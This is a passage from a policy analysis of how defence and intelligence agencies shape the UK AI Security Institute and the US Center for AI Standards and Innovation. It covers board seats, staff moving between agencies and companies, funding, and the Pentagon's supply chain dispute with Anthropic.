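Paul Christiano, one of the first members of the UK taskforce's board, also joined the committee in September 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported. The OpenAI Foundation described Christiano as a senior technical adviser at the US center, who would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal reduces the conflict of interest, but it also prevents him from helping the center with model evaluations, one of its main tasks.

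Nakasone does not represent the NSA at OpenAI. He had left government when he joined, and nothing in OpenAI's announcement gives the NSA a right to instruct him or name his successor. Keast-Butler, by contrast, was running GCHQ while she sat on the British board and could commit the agency's staff. Nakasone may still think in ways he shares with his old agency, but showing that this changed OpenAI's decisions would require the committee's papers.

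Anthropic separates advice from power more clearly. In August 2025 it launched a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council with 11 members. According to Reuters, they included former senators and former senior officials from the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, and the aim was to deepen ties with Washington and allied governments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* describes the council as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market. By either account, the council is mainly concerned with government use of Anthropic's models, so it is weak evidence about who shapes the company's safety testing.

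Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the stronger body, as it can elect a majority of the company's board. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that its members in October 2026 were health charity head Neil Buddy Shah, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Richard Fontaine and Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, and spent four years on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board, according to Anthropic. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology.

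Half the trustees have advised the US defence establishment, but none of them works for it. Stubbs is mainly an astronomer and a former dean of science at Harvard, so a category that includes both him and a GCHQ director is very broad. Counts of "national security" members are useful only if it is clear whether they cover current employers, past careers or any advisory work.

### Expertise against a narrower agenda

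The best argument for these seats is that security officials bring knowledge civilian bodies cannot get elsewhere. The director of GCHQ can lend staff to mark test questions, and she can warn a civilian team that a planned publication would help attackers. Security officials can also learn from other board members. On the British board, Bengio and Christiano had a chance to explain the risks of AI escaping human control to officials who might otherwise have thought mostly about hostile states and terrorists.

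The argument against these seats is that they can narrow what a board discusses. A board that meets a few times a year can cover only a few subjects, and members tend to raise the ones they know. The first seven members of the UK taskforce's board included no specialist in discrimination, employment or civil liberties. The US Homeland Security board had four members from civil rights and technology policy groups, and the department's framework covered bias and privacy. This difference fits the argument, but the two boards had different jobs, and President Biden's order creating the US board had already emphasized civil rights. The UK taskforce also started work on social effects without a specialist on its board.

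The case for expertise is stronger on this evidence, though it supports access to the agencies more than seats for their leaders. An oversight body could borrow GCHQ's testers for a technical group and leave the body's overall agenda to a board with a wider membership. It might lose some goodwill among the agency's leaders, which could be a real problem for a new body that needs clearances quickly.

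Charters and minutes can settle only part of the dispute. A charter shows who appoints the members, what they may do and whether they can vote. Good minutes show who came, what they discussed and what they concluded. Neither will record a telephone call the day before, or a proposal that an official quietly dropped. Minutes can also make a board look more powerful than it is, if officials brought it a decision they had already made for approval. Comparing the work plan from before and after a board meeting, with the members' comments attached, would reveal more about whether Keast-Butler's seat changed the taskforce's work.

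## Movement of staff between agencies, oversight bodies and companies

The "revolving door" is the movement of people, in either direction, between a public body and the organisations it oversees or works with. Unlike an adviser who visits a few times a year, someone who changes employer works full time in the new job, brings habits from the old one and sometimes wants to go back. Such a move can affect a body's decisions in four ways, each of which predicts different behaviour, although the term usually suggests favours.

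An official who hopes to work for an organisation may treat it leniently. This leniency would probably appear before the official changes jobs, extend to any organisation that might plausibly hire them, and peak when those organisations are recruiting. The same hope can also make an official stricter, because employers may want to hire someone who has been a tough opponent.

Loyalty to a former employer predicts favours after the move, for that employer and not its rivals. They should fade as old colleagues leave.

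If a shared professional outlook explains how these staff behave, they should not favour any particular organisation. A former intelligence officer may rank cyberattacks above discrimination as a risk from AI because her career taught her to, and she might do so even when her old agency wanted something else. People with the same training who never changed jobs should make the same judgement.

Useful knowledge predicts better work. Testers who have it find flaws that others miss, whoever gains or loses from the finding.

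The same person may bring useful knowledge, hopes of a future job, loyalty to a former employer and an outlook formed there. Recusals and waiting periods can limit the damage from job hopes and old loyalties, but they don't change the person's outlook, and they usually deprive the body of some of the knowledge it hired the person for.

### Who has led the UK institute

The institute's founding director, Ollie Ilott, had made his career at the centre of government. *Ollie Ilott*, an official biography, lists posts in the prime minister's private office, the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce and the civil service's work on Brexit. In August 2025 he became interim director general for AI in the institute's parent department. A year later he moved to lead the government's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

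His successor at the institute, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, where he had been chief AI officer. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, credits him with managing the risks of AI and speeding up its adoption "across the community". He became interim director in the autumn of 2025. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the institute confirmed the appointment only after a news site asked about it. Transformer wrote that the appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its partnerships with intelligence agencies. Both were reasonable guesses, but it was too early to observe either effect.

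Beaumont stayed for about a year. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he returned to a previous position at GCHQ in August 2026. His is the clearest case at either body of someone returning to a security agency that had employed him before. If he expected to return, he had an ordinary career reason not to annoy GCHQ while he ran the institute. There is no public information on whether he expected to, and nothing on record shows him going easy on the agency. His contacts at GCHQ were also valuable to the institute, which borrows secret expertise.

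The next director, Henry de Zoete, did not come from a security agency. He was the prime minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, when he helped to set up the institute, and his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, also describes him as a technology entrepreneur who has invested in over a hundred start-ups. Before that, he was an adviser to the education secretary Michael Gove and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). His investments are a more obvious place to look for a conflict of interest than anything to do with GCHQ, but the biography does not name the companies.

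Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. *Nate Burnikell*, his government biography, shows that he had been at the institute from the start, although UKTN presented him as joining it. He was head of safety in the preceding taskforce and later ran the institute's research and evaluation teams as a deputy director. The institute now calls both men its directors in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

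De Zoete had not worked for the security agencies, but the job involves regular dealings with them. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement for the post, *Director AISI*, made the director responsible for policy, operations and "engagement with the national security community", while an equal co-leader, the chief research officer, would run the science. The qualities sought included the ability to hold difficult positions with senior stakeholders and independence in dealing with AI developers, but the advertisement did not mention independence from the agencies.

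Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer, and from August 2025 she was also the prime minister's AI adviser. According to the Cabinet Office, at the end of September 2026 she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons, became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The title "security adviser" refers to the subject she advises on. Her official biographies show no work for an intelligence agency, so a count of security officials based on job titles would misclassify her.

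Companies and universities supplied most of AISI's scientific leadership. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report as the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024) announced that AISI had hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield from Oxford as research directors, along with 23 technical researchers. Of the five leaders AISI named on its website in June 2026, only Beaumont came from an intelligence agency. At least two, Leung and Irving, had worked for AI developers whose models the institute tests. Hogarth is a technology investor and must declare his outside interests under a code for public appointees (DSIT, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, 2025).

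The institute's wider staff also includes recruits from OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the national security community, but does not say how many. Some staff leave for non-profits. Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the institute, became head of a research charity in October 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

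### Who has led the US center

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, came from the White House's economic policy staff. During her year in charge, the center reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. She left in February 2025, shortly after President Trump took office (Insurance Journal, 2025), and is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic (Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* gives both posts). Critics of the revolving door look for this sequence, but one would also expect it of an AI official who needed work after a change of government. The center reached both agreements at the same time, so it is hard to see what special favour Anthropic received.

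Members of Kelly's leadership team had mixed backgrounds. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and Government Executive's *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists Adam Russell as the head of an AI division at the University of Southern California. Russell had earlier managed research programmes for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but a count based only on people's latest employer would have classed him as an academic.

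In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, for a post and then replaced him almost immediately. Accounts differ on how this happened. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department settled on someone else while Burns was still onboarding, and quotes an official thanking him for his willingness to serve. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

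Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk. If Straight Arrow News is right about the motive for Burns's removal, this dispute helped decide who could run a civilian testing body. The motive is uncertain, because neither account shows the Pentagon asking for the removal, and the White House or the Commerce Department could have acted without being asked. Still, the episode suggests a form of influence that lists of appointments miss, because the person affected does not appear on them.

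Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had the strongest defence background of any director. He spent seven years at the Office of Naval Research, partly as acting chief scientist, according to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. He then directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, which oversees ten of the national laboratories, before joining MITRE, according to ORAU, a consortium of research universities. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since, ANSI (2026) reported.

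| Director | In charge | Main earlier career | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollie Ilott (UK) | 2023 to 2025 | Prime minister's office, Cabinet Office | Director general for AI |
| Adam Beaumont (UK, interim) | 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ | GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete (UK) | Since August 2026 | Political adviser, entrepreneur | In post |
| Elizabeth Kelly (US) | February 2024 to February 2025 | White House economic policy | Anthropic |
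| Collin Burns (US) | A few days in April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Not announced |
| Chris Fall (US) | April to July 2026 | Naval research, Energy Department, MITRE | Not announced |
| Arvind Raman (US, acting) | Since July 2026 | Purdue University | In post |

Two of these seven directors had substantial careers in defence or intelligence, and together they were in charge for a little over a year. Turnover may matter more than background at the US center, because a director who lasts three months can hardly redirect a testing programme or defend one against a stronger agency.

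Officials can also gain a role in AI oversight without changing jobs. In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to help lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton is one of four leaders, and the force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). His earlier career was mostly in securities law, so he brings the intelligence agencies' interests to the role more than training in intelligence work.

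### Intermediaries and part-time officers

In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Its director, Isaac Harris, served 23 years in the US Navy and advised the defence secretary on China and technology, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, was briefly acting secretary of the Commerce Department, which houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

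The new Frontier Security Institute mainly proposes to act as a clearinghouse. AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share findings directly, and they dislike speaking publicly about threats that their own models reveal. *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, from a preview version of the institute's website, explains that the institute would collect findings from several companies, remove the names and pass a summary to federal officials. This could warn the government sooner. However, a private body would decide what the summary includes, and readers would struggle to check a finding without knowing which company it came from.

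Fellows of the Frontier Security Institute usually keep their main jobs at universities, AI companies, defence contractors or think tanks. They may also test models and support government purchases, according to the institute's *Leadership built for this mission*. This seems to conflict with its claim to have "no contracting incentive" in *Built for the decisions that actually get made*. The institute says it is independently governed, but the Center for AI Safety funds its work. The institute has no power over AI developers, and there is no public evidence yet that it has changed a government decision.

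In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201 and commissioned four technology executives into the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief. They were to spend about 120 hours a year advising the Army on technology. The Wall Street Journal reported that they would stay out of projects from which they or their companies could profit.

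That rule addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, an executive steering a contract to their employer. It does less to limit what executives take back to their companies. They will know what the Army finds difficult when they return to product meetings, and they may come to see military use of AI as normal business. The Army also gets candid technical advice from people it could not easily hire at a colonel's pay. The detachment advises the Army as a buyer of AI and has no announced role in safety testing, so it affects the oversight bodies only indirectly.

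### What studies of other revolving doors found

The best evidence on whether the hope of a future job affects officials' decisions comes from patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, some of whom later joined law firms that file applications there. Examiners have little say over which applications they receive, so the paper can compare how the same examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers, and it was strongest when firms were hiring. Loyalty to a former employer cannot explain the pattern, because the examiners had not yet worked for these firms. Later inventors also cited the resulting patents less often,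 which suggests that the patents were weaker.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, examines movement out of government. It measures how the income of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. Their revenue immediately fell by 24%, about $182,000 a year for the average lobbyist affected, and stayed lower. The lobbyists' skills had not suddenly changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. The study does not show that the senators changed any law in return.

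In financial regulation, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission across 284 civil cases. Lawyers who later joined private firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill, although there were signs of leniency in some groups.

Evidence on movement between defence agencies and companies usually consists of counts of the people who moved. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that 52 contractors had employed 2,435 recently departed senior and acquisition officials of the Defense Department in 2006. It estimated that at least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen. A follow-up in 2021 found more than 1,700 such people at 14 large contractors in 2019. These figures show that many officials move to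 contractors, but they include no comparison of contracting decisions, so they cannot show whether any contractor got a better contract as a result.

### What carries over to AI testing

The patent result applies best to movement between oversight bodies and AI companies. Testers can foresee a small number of likely employers, which pay far more than government and are nearly always hiring. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the UK institute attracts technical talent despite its lower salaries. A tester's leniency would look different from a patent examiner's, because neither testing body grants licences. A tester might soften a sentence in a report or stop probing a safeguard a day earlier.

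The hope of a future job probably has less influence when the prospective employer is a security agency, which can't offer more pay than OpenAI, unless the person is on loan or has a post to return to. For most people who arrive from the agencies, outlook and knowledge seem likelier mechanisms, though none of these studies isolates either one. The lobbying result suggests that connections lose value when the contact retires. If the UK institute's access to GCHQ depended on Beaumont's friendships, it should have become harder after he left in August 2026, but access based on formal agreements should have continued.

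There have been too few AI evaluations to repeat the patent study on them. If testers passed about two-thirds of cases, a researcher would need more than 400 decisions in each group to detect a shift of nine percentage points, which is similar in relative size to the patent effect. The US center had completed only a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026. But an oversight body could run a smaller experiment. It could remove the developers' names from a few hundred model transcripts, assign the transcripts at random to staff with different careers, and compare how severely each group marked them. Putting the names back on half the transcripts would separate favouritism towards a company from a general difference in outlook.

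### Clearances and cooling-off rules

Security vetting limits the pool of candidates. The director's post at the UK institute required "security check" clearance, which allows regular access to secret material and involves checks of criminal, financial and security service records. The post was open broadly to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to Europeans with settled status or similar rights, so an American or Chinese researcher would not normally qualify. The advertisement covers only this senior post, and requirements for other researchers may differ. In the United States, access to classified information is generally limited to citizens, which rules out many of the people who build frontier models.

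Security clearances take a long time to obtain, so an oversight body that needs staff quickly may also hire people from the agencies who already hold them, even if it does not prefer the agencies' views. In the United States, a Pentagon agency carries out most background investigations, although the employing department usually makes the final decision. The Pentagon agency therefore has a routine role in civilian hiring, but there is no sign that it has used this role to screen candidates for their opinions on AI.

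Clearance restricts people after they leave, too. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, former members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose information about that work without permission, even if doing so causes no damage. Former American intelligence officers often have to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. Rob Reich, on leave from a university, could speak freely about the US center's early months, but a career intelligence officer who saw an agency pressure an oversight body might need that agency's permission to describe it.

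Cooling-off rules mostly concern private employers. American law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, such as a contract. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department for a year. These rules would probably have stopped Kelly from representing Anthropic over the testing agreement reached under her, but they did not stop her from working there. Serving officials who are negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of matters that affect it. In Britain, senior civil servants need approval for outside jobs for two years after they leave, and the government can delay the move or ban them from lobbying.

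These rules largely don't cover moves between two parts of the same government. Beaumont could leave GCHQ for the institute and return without any waiting period, because he never entered private employment. Recusal could fill some of the gap. An interim director with a post waiting at GCHQ could hand a colleague any decision about publishing a result that the agency wanted to keep quiet. But the institute would then lose the director's expertise on the decisions a former GCHQ officer knows most about, as the US center already loses Christiano's on the decisions he is recused from.

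## Defence and intelligence money

A security institution has funding influence when an oversight body decides differently because it has the institution's money, hopes to get it, or fears losing it. Funding has to be renewed, unlike a board seat or a new recruit, so the funder gets regular chances to ask for something in return.

How much freedom a recipient has depends on the form the money takes. A core budget pays for an organisation as a whole, and its leaders decide how to divide it. A project grant pays for research on a subject the funder chose, usually for a few years, while the researchers pick the method and normally keep the right to publish. Under a contract for services, the customer specifies what it wants and may restrict who sees the result. A funder can threaten to withdraw any of these, without saying so if the recipient can guess, and the threat is strongest when the recipient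 has no other income.

A speaker at an event recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) argued that the form of funding matters more to a think tank's autonomy than who pays. Short project grants leave researchers little time to develop their own agenda, even when the grants come from several funders. If that is right, a testing body with a secure budget from a defence ministry could be freer than one that depends on six-month grants from charities.

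### Selection and steering

Suppose an intelligence agency funds ten university laboratories, and three years later eight of them work mainly on cyberattacks. If those eight already did so when they applied, the agency chose laboratories that already shared its interest. If only three did, the agency may have steered the other five, or they may have switched because cyberattacks became a popular subject everywhere.

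To tell these apart, a researcher would need the agency's scores for all applicants and each laboratory's publications for several years before and after the funding decision. The most useful comparison is between laboratories that narrowly won a grant and those that narrowly missed one, because the two groups should be alike in most other ways. Funders rarely release these scores, least of all in defence.

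Defence and intelligence funders can change a research field through their choice of laboratories, even if no researcher changes their views. Funded laboratories hire more staff and train more students, so their interests become more common. Ministers can't choose among several official AI testing bodies in this way, because each country has only one main body. They can steer that body or set up another alongside it.

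### Who pays the two oversight bodies

Civilian budgets pay for both bodies.

| Body | Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 2025/26 | £66 million | Budget |
| UK institute | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Plan from October 2025 |
| UK institute | Not stated | A further £120 million | Announced October 2026 |
| US center | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Voted by Congress |
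| US center | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Bill in the House of Representatives |

The first two British figures come from the research plans of DSIT (2025), then the institute's parent department, which meant the money to maintain current operations. The four-year total of £240 million was part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Funding the institute through a plan to get more use out of AI is a more obvious source of conflicting aims than anything in the defence budget. The extra £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), under the heading "AI Security". The institute also has over £15 million in research grants to give out, according to AISI.

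The US Congress now specifies an amount for the center, which it did not do at first. The fiscal 2026 agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which up to $10 million was for the center. House members cited the same two sums when they requested full funding for the next year in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Congress had still not settled the 2027 budget in the autumn, and the stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

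The US center's allocation is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, the Associated Press calculated in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The AP also reported an argument that closer ties to the White House might bring the center more money. Funding could then be a reward for giving up some independence from the White House, although nobody has shown that the White House offered such a bargain.

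Neither budget includes a payment from a defence or intelligence agency, but both leave out help in kind. The center could hardly replace what the nuclear laboratories lend it through the TRAINS taskforce on $10 million a year. An agency that stopped lending physicists would be withdrawing support as much as one that stopped funding, but no budget document would show it.

### Joint programmes and research grants

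Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research is the clearest case of a programme that oversight and intelligence bodies share. The government announced it in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget for one year. There is no sign that the institute depends on this money. The laboratory's partners include GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the UK institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the universities of Oxford and Belfast. It studies how attackers could subvert AI systems or use AI against Britain.

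American defence and intelligence research agencies have funded work on AI security since before the oversight bodies existed. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran GARD, a programme on defending models against inputs designed to fool them, and its researchers released testing tools that anyone can use. DARPA's newer SABER programme tests the AI in battlefield systems for weaknesses by attacking it. The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started TrojAI to detect hidden backdoors in models, and NIST ran the tests that compared the detectors. NIST was evaluating AI security for an intelligence sponsor several years before it housed the US center. That experience probably helped the center, and it may also have made such partnerships seem normal.

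Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, looked at what the US military asks for when it offers universities money. They took 46,175 calls for proposals from a public government database, narrowed them to the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and kept only the PDF files, leaving 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They made these searchable, grouped calls that recurred under nearly the same title, and sorted passages by topic with a statistical model. Then they read a selection closely, including three recurring programmes of "basic research" and a set of DARPA calls on AI.

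One 2024 fellowship call in the collection invited "blue sky" basic research, which is supposed to have no particular use in view, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. The same fellowship's neuroscience topic covered soldiers' resilience and recovery from brain injury in 2016, while later versions focused mostly on how the brain could inspire AI and how brain-machine interfaces could connect soldiers to it. Universities have reason to pay attention to such changes. Carnegie Mellon, for example, gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department.

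But the military also followed the researchers. In funding calls from 2017 and 2018, it dismissed deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, for its "crippling fragility", and several calls barred applicants from using it. The military began to treat deep learning as inevitable only from about 2020. In one social science programme, the phrase "belief formation" became "belief propagation", which is also the name of an algorithm that was fashionable at the time. Widder and colleagues call this two-way influence "mutual enlistment" and do not attribute intent to either side.

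Some research the military wanted overlaps with AI safety. In 2022, DARPA put out a call for autonomous systems that people could trust, because the Pentagon would not adopt them otherwise. Civilian testers could use the same methods to prove that a system behaves reliably, though DARPA wanted them so that the military could field the systems.

The study can't show whether funders changed what researchers worked on or chose researchers who were already doing the work they wanted. Grant calls describe the research a funder wants, and the study did not trace who won the grants or what the winners would have worked on without them. Widder and colleagues present their reading as indicative, and it does not measure how common these patterns are across the 7,187 documents. They disclose that they are critics of military AI, and Gururaja acknowledges that military money partly supports his work,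 though not this paper.

### Think tanks and RAND

Think tanks write many of the proposals that governments turn into rules for testing AI models, though they rarely test models themselves. The Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained US foreign policy, has built a public database of think tank funding. Sludge (2025) reported that Pentagon contractors gave $34.7 million to the top 50 foreign policy think tanks from 2019 to 2023, and that 18 of the 50 disclosed nothing about their funders. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) updates the data for 2024. It covers 75 think tanks and reports $7 million from contractors, nearly two-thirds of which went to the Atlantic Council, the Center for a New American Security and the Aspen Institute.

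These totals are minimums, since about 40% of the think tanks name no donors. They also can't support Quincy's suggestion, in the update's title, that contractors' money might explain why so many think tanks backed the war with Iran. Three of the supporters Quincy names disclose no donors, so the database can't show whether contractors paid them. Even where the others' donors match their opinions, contractors may have chosen to fund think tanks that were already hawkish.

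The US government gives think tanks far more than the contractors do. It gave the top think tanks $1.5 billion, according to an announcement of the same database, the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America*. The great majority went to RAND, a non-profit that runs research centres for the defence secretary's office, the Air Force, the Army and the Department of Homeland Security. RAND is more like an outside research department of the government than a donor-funded think tank, and security sponsors have long supplied more than half its revenue.

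Philanthropy paid for much of RAND's early work on the risks of advanced AI. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also reported that RAND had helped shape President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and their safety test results. Jason Matheny, RAND's president and a former White House official, told staff that the National Security Council and the defence and homeland security departments had asked RAND for analyses of catastrophic AI risk.

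Critics mostly objected to the philanthropist's money, while Matheny said the request came from the security agencies. Both may have mattered, but the funder's choice of someone it did not need to persuade explains a good deal. Matheny had worked on catastrophic risks for years and had already led a research centre at Georgetown University with Open Philanthropy's support. The grants probably let RAND hire more people to work on the subject and answer officials faster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

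### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is the best-documented case of steering. It is a charity with its own trustees, and it does research rather than oversight, although it is a partner in the AI security laboratory. Its main public funder is UKRI, the research funding agency. UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* describes five years of funding for work in health and the environment as well as defence, but Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push* gave the £100 million as an annual sum.

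In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. Kyle wanted defence and security at the core of the institute's activities and suggested a new leadership team to match, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. He wrote that its "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He also made future government funding depend on the institute's alignment with his plan, as National Technology News reported in *Tech minister tells Turing Institute to 'shift focus towards defence and security'*.

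Staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. UnHerd (2025) reported that they alleged a "toxic internal culture". Employees also alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). On 15 August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, published a reply agreeing to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, but Gurr wrote that defence should not be the institute's "sole focus".

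Innes announced her departure on 4 September, three weeks after the reply. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported that the institute was moving from numerous large projects to fewer initiatives. Computer Weekly counted 78 projects removed from its portfolio. In a November answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), a government minister told the House of Lords that Kyle had written "proposing a set of changes". That wording understates the letter, which linked the changes to funding.

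The institute probably would have changed without Kyle. It had already begun to overhaul its operations, and The Stack reported that the projects on their way out would be "closed, completed or spun out", so some of the 78 had simply finished. UnHerd blamed the institute's troubles on its own weak record, and presented the complaint as the work of staff whose projects had been cut. These are good reasons to expect a smaller and more focused institute, but they don't explain why it chose defence. The letter is by far the most likely cause of that choice. A list of the 78 projects with the date of each decision would show how many the institute had decided before July to end.

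On the public record, the pressure came from a civilian minister. No published document shows that the Ministry of Defence or GCHQ asked Kyle to write, so the case establishes steering towards security work but not influence by a security agency. The case is also relevant to the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department and has no trustees. A minister could change its direction by instructing its director, and there might be no letter that a newspaper could obtain.

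### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses of frontier models. The combined maximum is 80 times the US center's yearly allocation, though the Pentagon is not obliged to spend that much.

In a dispute over terms of use, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a few days to accept the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to compel it to cooperate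 under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as indispensable in the second. Anthropic refused the terms, and Hegseth announced the designation.

Congress wrote the supply chain laws mainly to prevent sabotage and spying, such as a foreign state tampering with equipment before the military buys it. The designation restricts the military's own use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic already earned billions of dollars a year, so losing the $200 million contract was a smaller problem than the risk of losing every customer that also sells to the Pentagon.

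Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in northern California ruled for the company on one designation, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

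The rulings concern different laws, so the later one did not overturn the earlier. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the later ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon, and the ruling leaves them a valid legal basis for the restrictions. However, the panel delayed the effect of its decision, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

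The case is mixed evidence that funding brings influence. The threat of withdrawal failed, since Anthropic gave up the money and kept its limits. Anthropic was also trying to influence the Pentagon, by attaching conditions to how a military customer could use its product. But every other AI company saw what could happen to a company that refused. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break. The Pentagon seems to have selected a supplier it could agree with, although OpenAI maintained that its agreement contained similar limits. Comparing the full contracts of all four companies from before and after February 2026 would show whether any company's terms had loosened.

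The dispute was about how the military may use a model, and there is little sign that it spread to safety testing. In May 2026, more than two months after the designation, the US center still counted Anthropic among its testing partners. The clearest link between the two is the removal of Collin Burns from the center's leadership, if his ties to Anthropic were the reason. The commerce secretary's June order on foreign access to Anthropic's models came from a different department than the designation and used different powers.

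### Security money in place of company money

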